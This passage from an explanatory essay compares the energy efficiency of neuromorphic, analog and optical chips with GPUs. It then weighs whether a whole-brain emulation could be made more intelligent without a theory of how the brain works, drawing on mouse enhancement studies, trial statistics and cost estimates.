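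Intel has put 1,152 of these chips into one machine, Hala Point, which it delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. The machine is for research into large-scale brain-based computing, according to Sandia's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*. Intel (2024) says it supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, uses at most 2,600 watts, and can process more than 380 trillion synapses a second. At full power, processing each synapse therefore takes at most about 7 picojoules, or 34 times the brain's figure.

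Intel also claims an efficiency of 15 trillion operations per second per watt on conventional networks. According to a footnote to the announcement, the test network received random noise as its input, so it performed no task and had no accuracy to report. Intel had removed nine tenths of the network's connections, and only a tenth of its units were active at a time, so the chips had to do only about one in a hundred of the full network's multiplications. The machine's claimed total of 20 quadrillion operations a second is about 20 times the sum of Intel's stated rates for synapses and neurons, so it probably counts mostly operations that the chips skipped. Skipping them is a real saving if a useful network can do without them, but the test doesn't show whether one can.

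Intel says Hala Point can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a brain. This is much easier than running the same number of cortical neurons that fast, because Hala Point's neurons average about 110 synapses each, while a cortical neuron has several thousand.

SpiNNaker2, from Dresden and Manchester, is built from many small conventional processors, which makes it easier to program with new kinds of neuron. One comparison suggests that this flexibility can increase energy use. *Neuromorphic computing for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process* (2025) estimates the energy that different chips would need to check for faults during metal 3D printing. For each decision, a GPU would use 0.6 microjoules, Loihi 0.82, an ordinary processor 17 and SpiNNaker2 22. The researchers calculated these numbers from published energies per operation and did not measure them on the chips,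 so they don't establish which machine is best. They do show that an event-driven design doesn't automatically use less energy, even on a small task.

### Analog circuits

A digital chip needs many transistors to add two numbers, but an analog circuit can add two currents by joining two wires. It can also multiply a voltage by a stored weight with a single adjustable resistor. Chirimuuta cites a 1998 analysis by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who found that analog computing can in principle use far less energy and far fewer parts than digital computing. But analog computing is more vulnerable to noise, because a disturbance too small to affect a digital result still changes an analog one.

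BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, has 512 analog neurons and about 131,000 synapses. In each neuron, the voltage on a capacitor follows the same equation as the voltage across a living cell's membrane, but it changes about a thousand times faster because electrons in a small circuit carry the current instead of ions in salt water. In 2022, Benjamin Cramer and his colleagues trained the chip to recognise handwritten digits. It got about 97% right and could process up to 85,000 images a second on less than 200 milliwatts, or about 2.4 microjoules per image.

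No two analog neurons on the chip behave identically, so the Heidelberg team ran the chip during training and used a conventional computer to adjust the weights until the network worked despite the differences. Each chip also holds so few synapses that reaching 10^14 would take about 760 million chips.

Many laboratories hope to fit more synapses on a chip with memristors, tiny components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. Most memristors change resistance by growing a metal filament. New Atlas' *Brain-like synapse chip computes at 'lightning speed', dissolves in mins* explains that these filaments grow unpredictably, so engineers struggle to make millions of them behave alike. It also describes an alternative from Suzhou, a flexible sheet of 100 synapses made from organic molecules. The synapses switch in 26 nanoseconds, but the 97.23% accuracy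 reported for recognizing handwriting comes from a simulation rather than a physical network.

Rager and Webster discuss an even looser imitation of brain tissue, in which a drop of nanowires dries on a surface and forms its own random network. These networks could be very cheap to make. But nobody can yet control how their connections change with experience, which Rager and Webster consider the main obstacle to using them for AI. They expect engineers to train the networks with the help of an external digital computer.

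Two newly funded projects, both still at the planning stage, address noise and training. WashU's *Grant funds hybrid system that could spur vast energy improvements to computing* (2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation has awarded more than $500,000 to Shantanu Chakrabartty, who wants to build a processor that exploits random noise at the scale of single electrons. According to IO+'s *Researcher receives 1.5 million for energy-efficient computers* (2026), the European Research Council has awarded Henk van Waarde at Groningen €1.5 million to develop circuits whose parts learn locally, without a central algorithm.

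### Light, superconductors and living cells

An electrical signal has to charge the whole wire that carries it, and a neuron with thousands of targets needs a lot of wire. Light can carry a signal without charging a wire. The physicist Jeffrey Shainline, working at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposed networks whose neurons communicate with faint flashes of light. In his design, a superconducting detector at each synapse registers a single photon (a particle of light) and adds a small current to a loop. When a neuron's total current passes a threshold, the neuron switches on a light source, and channels on the chip carry the flash to its targets.

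Shainline's group has demonstrated the synapse. In 2022, they reported one that could handle more than 10 million spikes a second and used about 33 attojoules per event (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules). The circuit works only a few degrees above absolute zero, and removing a joule of heat at that temperature takes roughly 1,000 joules of electricity. With cooling, the figure becomes

33 × 10^-18 × 1,000 ≈ 3 × 10^-14 joules,

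or 0.03 picojoules, about a sixth of what the brain uses. Other artificial synapses also use less energy than the brain's when they work in isolation: Rager and Webster cite a figure of about 0.001 picojoules per operation. But a single synapse is not a network, and the figure for Shainline's design leaves out the light source, which is the least efficient part and the hardest to build on silicon. The large networks remain a proposal.

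A Princeton team grew about 70,000 living neurons around a flexible mesh of electrodes and recorded from them for six months, according to Qazinform's *Princeton researchers merge living neurons with electronics to build bio-hybrid chip*. The team used electrical pulses to strengthen or weaken selected connections, then trained a conventional algorithm to read the network's responses. Together, the network and the algorithm could distinguish patterns that differed in place or timing. Chirimuuta's argument favours this kind of machine, but so far it does much less than the digital chips, and nobody knows how much energy a larger version would use.

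### Why frontier models still run on GPUs

Chips with memory beside computation are efficient, but the largest AI companies don't use them for everything, mainly because a GPU can fetch a weight once and use it on many inputs. A brain has only one stream of experience, so it can't do this.

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights for the chip. Each weight is negative, zero or positive with a fixed size, so the chip can replace most multiplication with addition. A language model generates one token at a time because each depends on the last, but it can process many tokens of a prompt together.

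| Task | Loihi 2 (estimated) | H100, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 405 mJ per token | about 10,000 mJ per token |
| Reading a 500-token prompt | 3.7 mJ per token | 6.1 mJ per token |
| Reading a 16,000-token prompt | 3.7 mJ per token | 0.9 mJ per token |

When generating text for one user, the H100 uses about 25 times as much energy per token as Loihi 2. When reading a long prompt, it uses a quarter as much as Loihi 2. The H100's energy per token falls by a factor of 11,000 from generating to reading, with the same model, because thousands of prompt tokens share each fetch of a weight and keep the whole chip busy.

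A company with many customers can also get much of this benefit when generating text, by processing their requests together. Small GPUs benefit from this too. *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) compares Loihi 2 with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a low-power GPU for devices such as robots, on recognising spoken digits. Processing more recordings at once cut the Jetson's energy per recording by up to 20 times, but each answer took longer. That delay is acceptable in a data centre but not in a robot that has to react to one stream of sound, so brain-like chips are most attractive for machines that work in real time.

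The figures for Loihi 2 in the table are also preliminary. Abreu and colleagues, two of whom list Intel Labs as an affiliation, ran one block of the model on one chip and estimated the rest. They found that Loihi 2 used about half the energy of a Jetson per token written, but the Jetson was running different models. One of these, Qwen2-500M, is stronger than the model adapted for Loihi 2, averaging 51.1 on the team's language tests compared with 39.6. The team attributes most of that gap to better training and expects its own model could improve.

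Training favours the GPU even more than reading does, because a developer can process millions of tokens before each change to the weights, so each weight fetched from memory is used many times. Backpropagation, the standard training method, then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. This is difficult with spikes because they are all or nothing, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on a spike but occasionally makes one appear or disappear. Researchers have found ways round this. Eventprop, for example, calculates the exact effect of a change in weight from how it shifts the timing of spikes. Backpropagation also suits analog circuits badly, which is the starting point of van Waarde's project.

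Low precision works well enough for running a model but makes training one harder. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. Most training steps are far smaller than the gap between neighboring values, so rounding would leave the weight unchanged. NorthPole is therefore designed to run networks that have already been trained. To prepare the 8-billion-weight model for it, DeBole and colleagues had to retrain the model for up to two weeks on eight H100s.

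Software also makes switching hard. Each neuron on Loihi 2 has access only to its own state, so adding up the squares of a layer's signals, a single routine command on a GPU, requires special neurons that collect messages from all the others. Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code for such steps and replace two common mathematical functions with approximations. GPU programmers have had nearly two decades to build libraries that handle these details.

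Skipping zeros doesn't always save memory either. About 35% of the weights in Abreu and colleagues' model are zero, and Loihi 2 saves energy by not calculating with them. But listing the positions of the nonzero weights would take 7.5 times as much memory as storing every weight, including the zeros. Many frontier models get a similar saving in a form that suits GPUs better. They contain large blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token.

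### What AI took from neuroscience

Brain-inspired algorithms have had more influence on AI than brain-inspired chips, though the borrowing was often loose.

The clearest gain is in computer vision. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at one angle and in one place, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere within a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in 1980 in a network that alternated layers of the two kinds of cell. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar layered network with backpropagation, and its descendants dominated computer vision through the 2010s. The brain inspired the wiring of these networks but not their training method. Each layer also uses the same small set of weights at every position in the image, which a brain can't do because each of its synapses sits in one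 place.

Ideas about reward-prediction learning moved from animal research to computer science and back. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto started from theories of how animals learn from rewards and developed a method in which a program predicts its future reward and learns from the difference between one prediction and the next. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that monkey brain cells that release the chemical dopamine fire in much the pattern this method requires. Computer scientists were already using the method by then, so the finding was less a source of the idea than evidence that it was sound.

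Replay has a similar history. When rats sleep after running through a maze, their neurons repeat some of the firing patterns from the run. In 2015, DeepMind's program for playing Atari games stored its recent experiences and learned from random samples of them, and its designers compared this to what the brain does. In Breakout, the program scored about 317 with replay and 10 without it. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced replay for machines in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published the best-known evidence from sleeping rats.

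Large language models borrow much less from the brain. Their units are distant descendants of a 1943 model of the neuron. The attention mechanism, which lets each token draw information directly from all earlier ones, shares little with attention in the brain besides its name. The models are trained with backpropagation, which nobody has found in a brain. Most deployed models also keep their weights fixed during use, whereas a person's synapses change throughout the day.

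### A hundred million words

Children learn language from far fewer words than these models do. By about the age of 13, a child has heard up to roughly 100 million words. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words:

27 × 10^12 ÷ 10^8 = 270,000 childhoods.

This exaggerates the child's advantage in some respects. Qwen3 learned more than a hundred languages, along with programming and a vast number of facts that no adolescent knows. The child also sees and touches what people are talking about. Zheng and Meister put the input from the senses at 10^9 bits a second. At that rate, 13 years of waking life supply about 2 × 10^17 bits, several hundred times as many as the model's text contains. Most of those bits are repetitive, though, and children born blind still learn to talk well, so the extra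 input can't be the whole explanation.

Evolution gave the child a head start too. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while the brain's synapses may store about 60,000 gigabytes. So genes could supply good learning rules and a rough wiring plan, but not the strengths of individual synapses.

Since 2023, researchers have competed each year in BabyLM to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. Each model can train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version, many of them from transcribed speech and children's books. The organisers then test its grammar and its performance on other language tasks. Alex Warstadt and his fellow organisers reported that the best entries in the first year outscored some models trained on trillions of words. However, the competition's tests cover much less than people now expect of a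 language model.

Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by training on simple sentences before harder ones, but this mostly failed. The winners improved the network's architecture, and others did well with shorter passages of text or with distillation. The 2024 winner combined two standard training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. No entry in that year's track for images and text beat the organisers' baseline models. The organisers also found that scores rose strongly with the amount of computation used. A model can partly make up for a shortage of words by going over the same ones many times, and in 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes.

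BabyLM has shown that ordinary models waste much of their data, but its gains have come mainly from engineering and extra computation. It hasn't uncovered the method children use to learn language.

Investors have nevertheless put large sums into both of the brain's advantages. Unconventional AI, founded by the chip entrepreneur Naveen Rao, raised $475 million in December 2025 to build computers that approach the brain's energy efficiency. In January 2026, the laboratory Flapping Airplanes announced $180 million in funding to find ways of training AI on much less data. Its founders see the brain as proof that this is possible but don't plan to copy it closely. These sums are hundreds of times larger than the grants to Chakrabartty and van Waarde, but they reflect investors' confidence and aren't evidence that either approach works.

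### Where the gains came from

NorthPole and Loihi 2 save energy by copying strengths of the brain, which keeps memory where the computation happens and uses little energy on silent neurons. By the rough measure used here, the chips still need about 20 times as much energy as the brain, or more, for each use of a weight. They also lose much of their lead over GPUs when many inputs can share the same weights.

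Engineers have made machines more capable mostly by departing from the brain's design to avoid its limits. A language model can read thousands of tokens at once, learn from more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, and pass everything it has learned to another machine as a file. Backpropagation can calculate how every weight in a network contributed to an error. These abilities require large amounts of energy and data.

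The success of frontier models only indirectly supports the idea of improving a copied brain. They show that a machine free of biological limits can do a great deal, but nobody made them by taking a brain and removing its inefficiencies. BrainScaleS-2 comes much closer, because it keeps the neuron's equations and replaces the slow ions. This made it a thousand times faster, but it has only 512 neurons and uses a conventional computer to train them.

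## Can a mind be improved without understanding how it works?

An analog chip that replaces a neuron's slow ions with fast electrons solves the same equations. An emulated person on such hardware would have the same ideas sooner. To make her cleverer, an engineer would have to change the brain itself. Yet much of the appeal of emulation is that engineers can copy the brain without knowing how it works.

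Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, singles out emulation for this reason. He divides the case for superintelligence into three premises: people will create AI of human level, they will soon extend it beyond the most intelligent human, and that AI will design better and better successors. The possibility of emulation is one of his main reasons for expecting human-level AI at all. But it fits badly with his claim that people will soon go further, which he calls the extension premise and defends like this:

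1. If people create human-level AI, they will do it by an extendible method.
2. They will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will produce an AI more intelligent than any human.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. The argument depends on whether the method that first produces human-level AI is extendible. Chalmers thinks most candidates are. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and they can refine a learning algorithm or let it learn for longer. But human reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, and parents can't produce a genius by getting better at it. Emulation has a similar limit. Correcting the errors in an early emulation may make it more intelligent, but once it matches the original brain, more accuracy adds no intelligence.

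Chalmers allows several ways around this, all of which require another method in addition to emulation. Emulated researchers, working fast or in large groups, might discover an extendible method sooner than biological ones would. Engineers might modify the emulated brains. Or scientists might study the emulations to learn how thinking works, then use that knowledge to build something else.

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing anything more intelligent than a human would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that people could copy a brain by brute force first and develop the theory later, once they can easily experiment on the copy. He also points out that the extension premise requires only a small improvement. This helps emulation because engineers can choose whom to copy. If they copied one of the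 best mathematicians alive, a slight improvement might be enough to exceed every human at mathematics, though most forecasters of superintelligence have much more than that in mind.

### How much an engineer has to know

Possible changes to an emulated brain differ greatly in the understanding they require.

| Change | Examples | What the engineer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and number | Faster chips, more copies | Nothing about how the brain thinks |
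| Quantities | More cortex, more receptors of one type, less of a transmitter | Whether the altered brain does better, which takes a reliable test |
| Design | A new region for programming, a different learning rule, a wider path from the senses to decisions | What the existing parts compute and how a new one would work with them |

Changing quantities is the most interesting case for somebody who can copy a brain but can't explain it. Sotala suggests that an upload could imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic engineering on itself. The main contributor to *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online forum thread, expects emulations to be so easy to alter that they would soon stop being copies of anyone. Engineers could make any neuron fire at will and set the number of receptors on its surface, including in patterns that genes never produce. They could run billions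 of cheap experiments and would quickly learn how the brain's structure produces its abilities.

However, an engineer can alter only what the model contains. A point neuron has no NMDA receptors, for example, so she can't give it more of them. Simplifications that reduce the computation an emulation needs also leave fewer quantities to adjust.

The number of possible changes is a problem too. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. Suppose a very detailed emulation let an engineer turn each protein up or down in any of 100 brain regions. She would have

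20,000 × 2 × 100 = 4 million

single changes to try, and about 8 × 10^12 pairs of changes. She would need some idea of where to start, and she could get it from drugs, injuries and natural differences between people.

Redesign is harder. One example is the mental module for programming that Sotala discusses, which Yudkowsky calls a "codic cortex". People see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light because the visual system corrects for the lighting. A codic cortex would similarly have to recognise that two programs written in quite different ways calculate the same thing. Its designer would need to know which features of the code to extract and how to present them to the rest of the brain before she could build a version to test.

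### Why evolution has not done it already

Chalmers considers the objection that humans sit at a local maximum, a point from which no easy path leads to greater intelligence. He finds this implausible at first glance, since it would be surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting what is possible. But a local maximum would be a bigger problem for emulation than for other kinds of AI, because an engineer who copies a brain has to start from human intelligence, while the designer of an artificial network can start somewhere else.

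Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, suggest judging any proposed improvement by asking why humans have not already evolved to have it. If there is no good answer, there is reason to suspect a hidden drawback. They had drugs and genetic changes for living people in mind, but the method also applies to emulations.

One good explanation for why evolution hasn't already made an improvement is that the trade-offs have changed. Scarce food and the width of the birth canal favoured limits on brain growth, even if larger brains were cleverer. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, and surgeons can deliver a baby by caesarean section, so Bostrom and Sandberg would be willing to try a slightly longer period of brain growth. An emulation has neither limit, although its owner has to pay for the extra chips.

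Another answer is that evolution favoured traits that left more descendants, which aren't always the traits people want. A gift for mathematics may not have left more descendants. Bostrom and Sandberg think this answer still needs to explain how the gift would have reduced their number. If nobody can think of a plausible way, a change that produces the gift may also have an important effect that nobody has noticed, such as a serious illness.

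Evolution may also have been unable to make the change. It could not build silicon chips, for example. It also may not have had enough time. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. Harmful intermediate steps can also block an improvement. People might be healthier without an appendix, but a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so natural selection can't remove it by shrinking it step by step, whereas a surgeon can remove it in one operation.

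Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) explain in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* why an engineer might escape such traps. She can start with a goal, work out all the changes it requires and make them together, but to do this she needs a theory of how the mind works. An engineer who instead tries small random changes on copies and keeps the best ones is searching much as evolution did, and can get stuck in the same way.

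She would at least be searching for something different from what evolution selected for. If human brains are at a local maximum, it is a maximum of reproductive success in the conditions our ancestors faced. Any small change from there would have reduced the number of descendants, but some of those changes may improve reasoning. So the local-maximum objection doesn't rule out gains from adjusting quantities.

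The same method also gives reason for caution about changes such as removing an emulation's need for sleep. An emulation doesn't need to save energy at night, but sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, and an emulation that copies the brain faithfully may need them too.

### Animals with altered brains

Experiments on animals show that changing a quantity in the brain, such as the amount of one protein, can improve learning. In 1999, Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and their colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, a protein found in some NMDA receptors. The extra copies were active mainly in the forebrain. Receptors that contain NR2B stay open longer, so they can link two signals that arrive further apart in time. Young animals have more NR2B than adults. The team compared the altered mice with normal mice.

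In one test, each mouse explored two objects, and the researchers later replaced one of them. A mouse that remembers the remaining object spends more time with the new one. Altered and unaltered mice did equally well after an hour. The altered mice did better after one day and after three, but their advantage was gone after a week. They were also faster at learning to find a platform hidden under water, and they formed stronger memories of places and sounds associated with an electric shock.

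Other studies support the result. Wang, Cui and colleagues repeated it in rats (*Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, 2009). Cui, Jin and colleagues found better working memory in mice (*Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation*, 2011). The review *Enhancement of physiology via adaptive transcription* cites a benefit in old animals and lists several other genes that improve memory in mice when researchers raise the genes' activity.

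The extra NR2B had a drawback. It also appeared in forebrain areas that process pain, including the anterior cingulate cortex. According to *NMDA Receptor Dependent Long-term Potentiation in Chronic Pain*, the mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly than usual after an inflammation. *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* describes an experiment in which they were unusually sensitive to touch one and three days after an injection that causes inflammation. Bostrom and Sandberg's question of why adults have so little NR2B would have been a good reason to look for such a drawback.

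Other changes improved one kind of learning and damaged another. Mice with extra AC1, an enzyme involved in strengthening synapses, recognised objects better but were slower to stop fearing a place where they had received shocks, according to *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice*. Losing a fear that no longer makes sense is a form of learning too. Blocking another enzyme, calcineurin, strengthened fear memories and also made them harder to unlearn.

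An emulation might avoid some of these drawbacks. An engineer could add NR2B to the hippocampus and leave the anterior cingulate alone, which is hard to do by breeding mice. But she would have to know that the anterior cingulate matters for pain, and some understanding of what each region does would save her a lot of testing.

Researchers have also given mice human genes. In 2021, Ewoud Schmidt, Franck Polleux and colleagues reported that mice with SRGAP2C, a gene that humans have and other living animals lack, had more connections between areas of the cortex and were better at learning a task that involved telling sensations apart. Another human gene, ARHGAP11B, makes the fetal brain produce more cortical neurons. Lei Xing, Wieland Huttner and colleagues found in 2021 that mice with this gene grew a larger cortex, kept it as adults, had more flexible memories and were less anxious. When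 members of the same research group put the gene into marmoset monkeys, the fetuses developed a larger, more folded cortex. The researchers ended those pregnancies, so nobody knows how the monkeys would have behaved.

In 2013, Xiaoning Han, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues transplanted human cells into newborn mice. The cells developed into glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and spread through the forebrain. As adults, the mice learned mazes and fear associations faster than untreated mice. Mice that received mouse glia instead did not learn faster, so the operation alone can't explain the gain.

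The experiments with human genes and cells are weaker evidence that a human brain could be improved than they seem. They gave mice some of the features that evolved in human ancestors, and an emulated human brain would already have all of these. Extra NR2B is more relevant, because normal adult humans don't have it. Most of the changes also acted while the brain was growing, whereas an emulation copies an adult brain. ARHGAP11B would do nothing for an emulation unless the model also included fetal development.

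### Would a bigger brain think better?

Brain size is the most obvious thing to change. Bostrom and colleagues note that the human brain grew rapidly during evolution, which suggests that fairly simple genetic mechanisms control its size. People with larger brains also do slightly better on intelligence tests. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of 0.33, and the 2021 update gives 0.4. Larger studies have found weaker links, such as the correlation of 0.19 that Gideon Nave and colleagues measured in more than 13,000 British adults in 2019.

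IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. With a correlation of 0.2, a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average has a predicted advantage of

0.2 × 15 = 3 points.

With a correlation of 0.4, it would be 6 points. A correlation of 0.2 means brain size accounts for only 4% (0.2²) of the variation in scores.

One standard deviation in brain volume is roughly a tenth of the average. If the trend continued, an average person would need a brain about three times the normal size to gain 60 points. There is no evidence that the trend holds that far, because no healthy person has a brain anywhere near that size.

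The correlation also doesn't show that adding volume would raise anybody's score. Good childhood nutrition, for example, might increase both brain size and scores. Men's brains are on average about a tenth larger than women's, yet their average scores are nearly the same. The best evidence for a causal link comes from families. James Lee and colleagues reported in 2019 that siblings with larger brains tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after allowing for measurement error. Siblings share parents and a home, so differences between families can't explain this. But siblings with larger brains may also differ in other ways, such as having had a healthier infancy or different genes.

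Even if a larger brain does help people, those who have one grew up with it. An engineer who adds cortex to an adult emulation has to connect it to the existing brain, and the new synapses have not been shaped by learning. The added cortex might only create noise at first, and the emulated person might need years to make use of it.

### Testing an altered mind

An engineer who doesn't know why a change works depends entirely on tests, so she has to choose them well. IQ tests predict success at school and work because people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Chalmers warns that such correlations among humans may not hold in artificial systems. An altered brain might solve puzzles faster without getting better at anything else.

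Testing many changes makes this worse. If an engineer tries 1,000 changes that have no effect and accepts any result that would arise by chance only one time in twenty, about 50 of the changes will look like improvements. Retesting those with new questions would rule out most of them, but it would not rule out a change that improves only test-taking skill.

A side effect can also look like a benefit. A mouse that feels a shock more strongly will probably remember it better, even if its memory hasn't improved. Tang's mice responded normally to brief pain and also did well in tests without shocks, so greater sensitivity to pain probably doesn't explain their results. The results from the mice with ARHGAP11B are harder to interpret because those mice were calmer, and an anxious animal may do badly in an unfamiliar test whatever its abilities.

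Damage to motivation can be hard to notice. Many people with Parkinson's disease take drugs that imitate dopamine, which help them move. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in 17% of those taking these drugs, compared with 7% of those not taking them. A test of movement or memory would not have revealed these behaviours. Patients may also hide them or not see them as a problem.

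Asking an altered emulation whether it feels well therefore isn't enough. Sotala imagines an upload that relieves its grief by making itself believe that its dead friends are still alive, and notes that it may no longer want to be repaired. Someone else has to judge, and an unaltered copy of the same person would be well placed to do so because it knows what that person cared about before the change. The copy might still object to harmless changes or miss one that develops slowly.

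Some harm would take years to appear. A small error in the strength of synapses can build up unnoticed, and a person can lose interest in her work so gradually that no monthly test detects it. Sotala mentions mathematical proof as an alternative to testing. A mind might try to prove that a change would leave its goals intact before making it. But a proof needs an exact statement of what the goals are and how the brain represents them, and somebody who has only copied the brain doesn't have one.

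### What exact copies add, and what they cost

Emulation gives experimenters a great advantage because copies of one person start out identical. In an ordinary trial, the treated and untreated groups contain different people, and their differences hide small effects. With emulations, an engineer can alter one copy, leave another alone, give both the same experiences, and attribute any systematic difference to the change. She can also restore a copy saved before a test and give it the same test again, with no memory of the questions.

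Suppose she wants to detect a gain of 3 IQ points. With different people in each group, scores vary by a standard deviation of 15 points, and each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 ÷ 3)² ≈ 390 people.

(The 1.96 and 0.84 stand for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain.) The scores of copies of one person differ only as much as her own score varies between sittings. If that variation is 5 points, the last term becomes (5 ÷ 3)², and each group needs only about 44 copies. The result would apply only to her, but that may be all the engineer wants.

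The main obstacle is the price. At the earlier estimate of $40,000 an hour for a detailed emulation running in real time, trials would cost the following.

| Trial | Cost |
|---|---|
| 88 copies (44 altered, 44 not) for one day | $84 million |
| One altered copy for a year | $350 million |
| 1,000 changes, each on one copy for a week | $6.7 billion |
| 88 copies for a year | $31 billion |
| A million changes, each on one copy for a year | $350 trillion |

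At this price, nobody could afford the forum thread's billions of cheap experiments or the long tests on millions of copies that Sotala imagines. A million tests lasting a year each would cost about three times the world's annual economic output. Cheaper hardware would reduce every figure in proportion, but even at a thousandth of the price, those million tests would cost $350 billion.

Even the $31 billion trial would give limited reassurance. If none of the 44 altered copies had a breakdown during the year, the usual rule (3 ÷ 44) would still put the 95% upper limit on the risk at about 7% a year. More copies would narrow the range, but a one-year trial would still miss a problem that takes ten years to develop.

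The experiments might also be unethical, because every failed change may harm something that thinks and feels like a person. Mice can't consent to chronic pain. A copy might be able to refuse an experiment, but it could still be forced to take part if somebody else owned its hardware.

### A chip that resisted explanation

Chalmers expects theory to follow once scientists can experiment on an emulation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried something similar on a much simpler machine, the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, traced all its wiring and built a simulation that could run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of the games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviour and analysed the chip with the standard methods of neuroscience.

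The researchers had better data than any neuroscientist has had about a brain. They knew every connection, and they could record every transistor at every moment and disable any of them. When they disabled the transistors one at a time, some proved necessary for one game but not for the other two. These transistors perform simple operations that happen to matter in that game. It would be a mistake to call any of them the *Donkey Kong* transistors, because no part of the chip is devoted to any game.

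Other methods also produced plausible but unhelpful results. Some transistors switched more often when a point on the screen had a certain brightness, like neurons that respond to a particular stimulus, but this did not explain what those transistors did. Averaging the activity over a region of the chip gave rhythms like those in brain recordings. One statistical technique picked out signals related to the chip's clock and to reading and writing memory, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them only because they already knew how the chip worked. None of the methods revealed how the processor fetches, decodes and carries out instructions.

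The chip differs from a brain in ways that limit the comparison. Disabling one transistor can stop the whole processor, while a brain loses neurons all the time and keeps working. These methods may also suit the brain's structure better. Jonas and Kording applied existing methods, and an experimenter with years to work on the problem might design better ones. Engineers understand the 6502, but they have the theory of digital computers to guide them.

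Someone who has the simulated chip but lacks that theory can still run it faster, copy it and play every game it supports. Adding a thousand transistors at random would not improve the games and would probably break them. Complete data is enough to copy a machine like this, but redesigning it requires some idea of what its parts are for.

### The success of deep learning

Deep learning, the method of training large artificial networks that produced today's AI systems, is the best counterexample to this caution. Researchers improved these networks for years without a good theory of why they work. In a well-known contest for recognising photographs, the winning network of 2012 failed to give the right answer in five guesses about 15% of the time. By 2015, the best entry failed less than 4% of the time.

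Some of the methods worked for reasons their inventors misunderstood. In 2015, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which keeps the signals in each layer of a network within a steady range. With it, one network reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy thought it helped because each layer no longer had to adapt to shifting signals from the layer before. In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues made the signals shift again by adding noise after the normalisation, and the network still trained well. By then, engineers had been using the method for three years. In 2020, Noam Shazeer found a better kind of layer for language models. He jokingly credited "divine benevolence" for its success and offered no explanation.

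So people can improve an intelligent system without understanding it. Whether they could improve an emulation the same way depends on three conditions that helped deep learning.

The first was that experiments were cheap. The winning network of 2012 took less than a week to train on two graphics cards made for video games, and thousands of researchers were testing and discarding ideas at once. Running a human emulation for an hour would cost more than training that network.

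A mouse emulation would cost much less. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, or one for every 1,200 in a human brain. If the price falls in proportion, an hour would cost about $33 and a year less than $300,000. An engineer could try thousands of changes on emulated mice and keep the best few for humans. This is probably the most practical way to improve a brain by trial and error, but some results in mice don't hold for people. Between 2002 and 2012, more than 99% of the Alzheimer's drugs in human trials failed, although many had looked promising in mice. Some human abilities, such as language, can't be tested in a mouse at all.

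Deep learning also had clear scores, such as how often a network correctly identified a dog in a photograph or how well a language model predicted the next word. Researchers could measure progress in minutes by testing the network on examples it had not seen before. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to do better on many other tasks. Nobody has a score like that for a human mind, least of all one that covers judgment, persistence and sanity over several years.

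Finally, artificial networks improve smoothly as they grow. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls in proportion to the number of its weights raised to the power of –0.076, as long as it has enough data and training. Ten times as many weights multiply the error by

10^-0.076 ≈ 0.84,

a reduction of 16%. The curve is so regular that developers can use small models to predict how a large one will do before they pay for it. No such curve exists for human brains. The link between size and test scores is weak, and it covers only the narrow range of sizes found in healthy people.

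The smooth gains also come from training each larger network from the beginning, which for a brain would mean going through childhood. Raising one enlarged emulation from birth to 18 would cost about $6.3 billion if it ran in real time. At five times that speed, the fastest that looked possible on existing chips, it would cost $1.3 billion and take more than three and a half years. The engineer would also need a model of how an infant brain develops, and a family or something like one to bring up the child.

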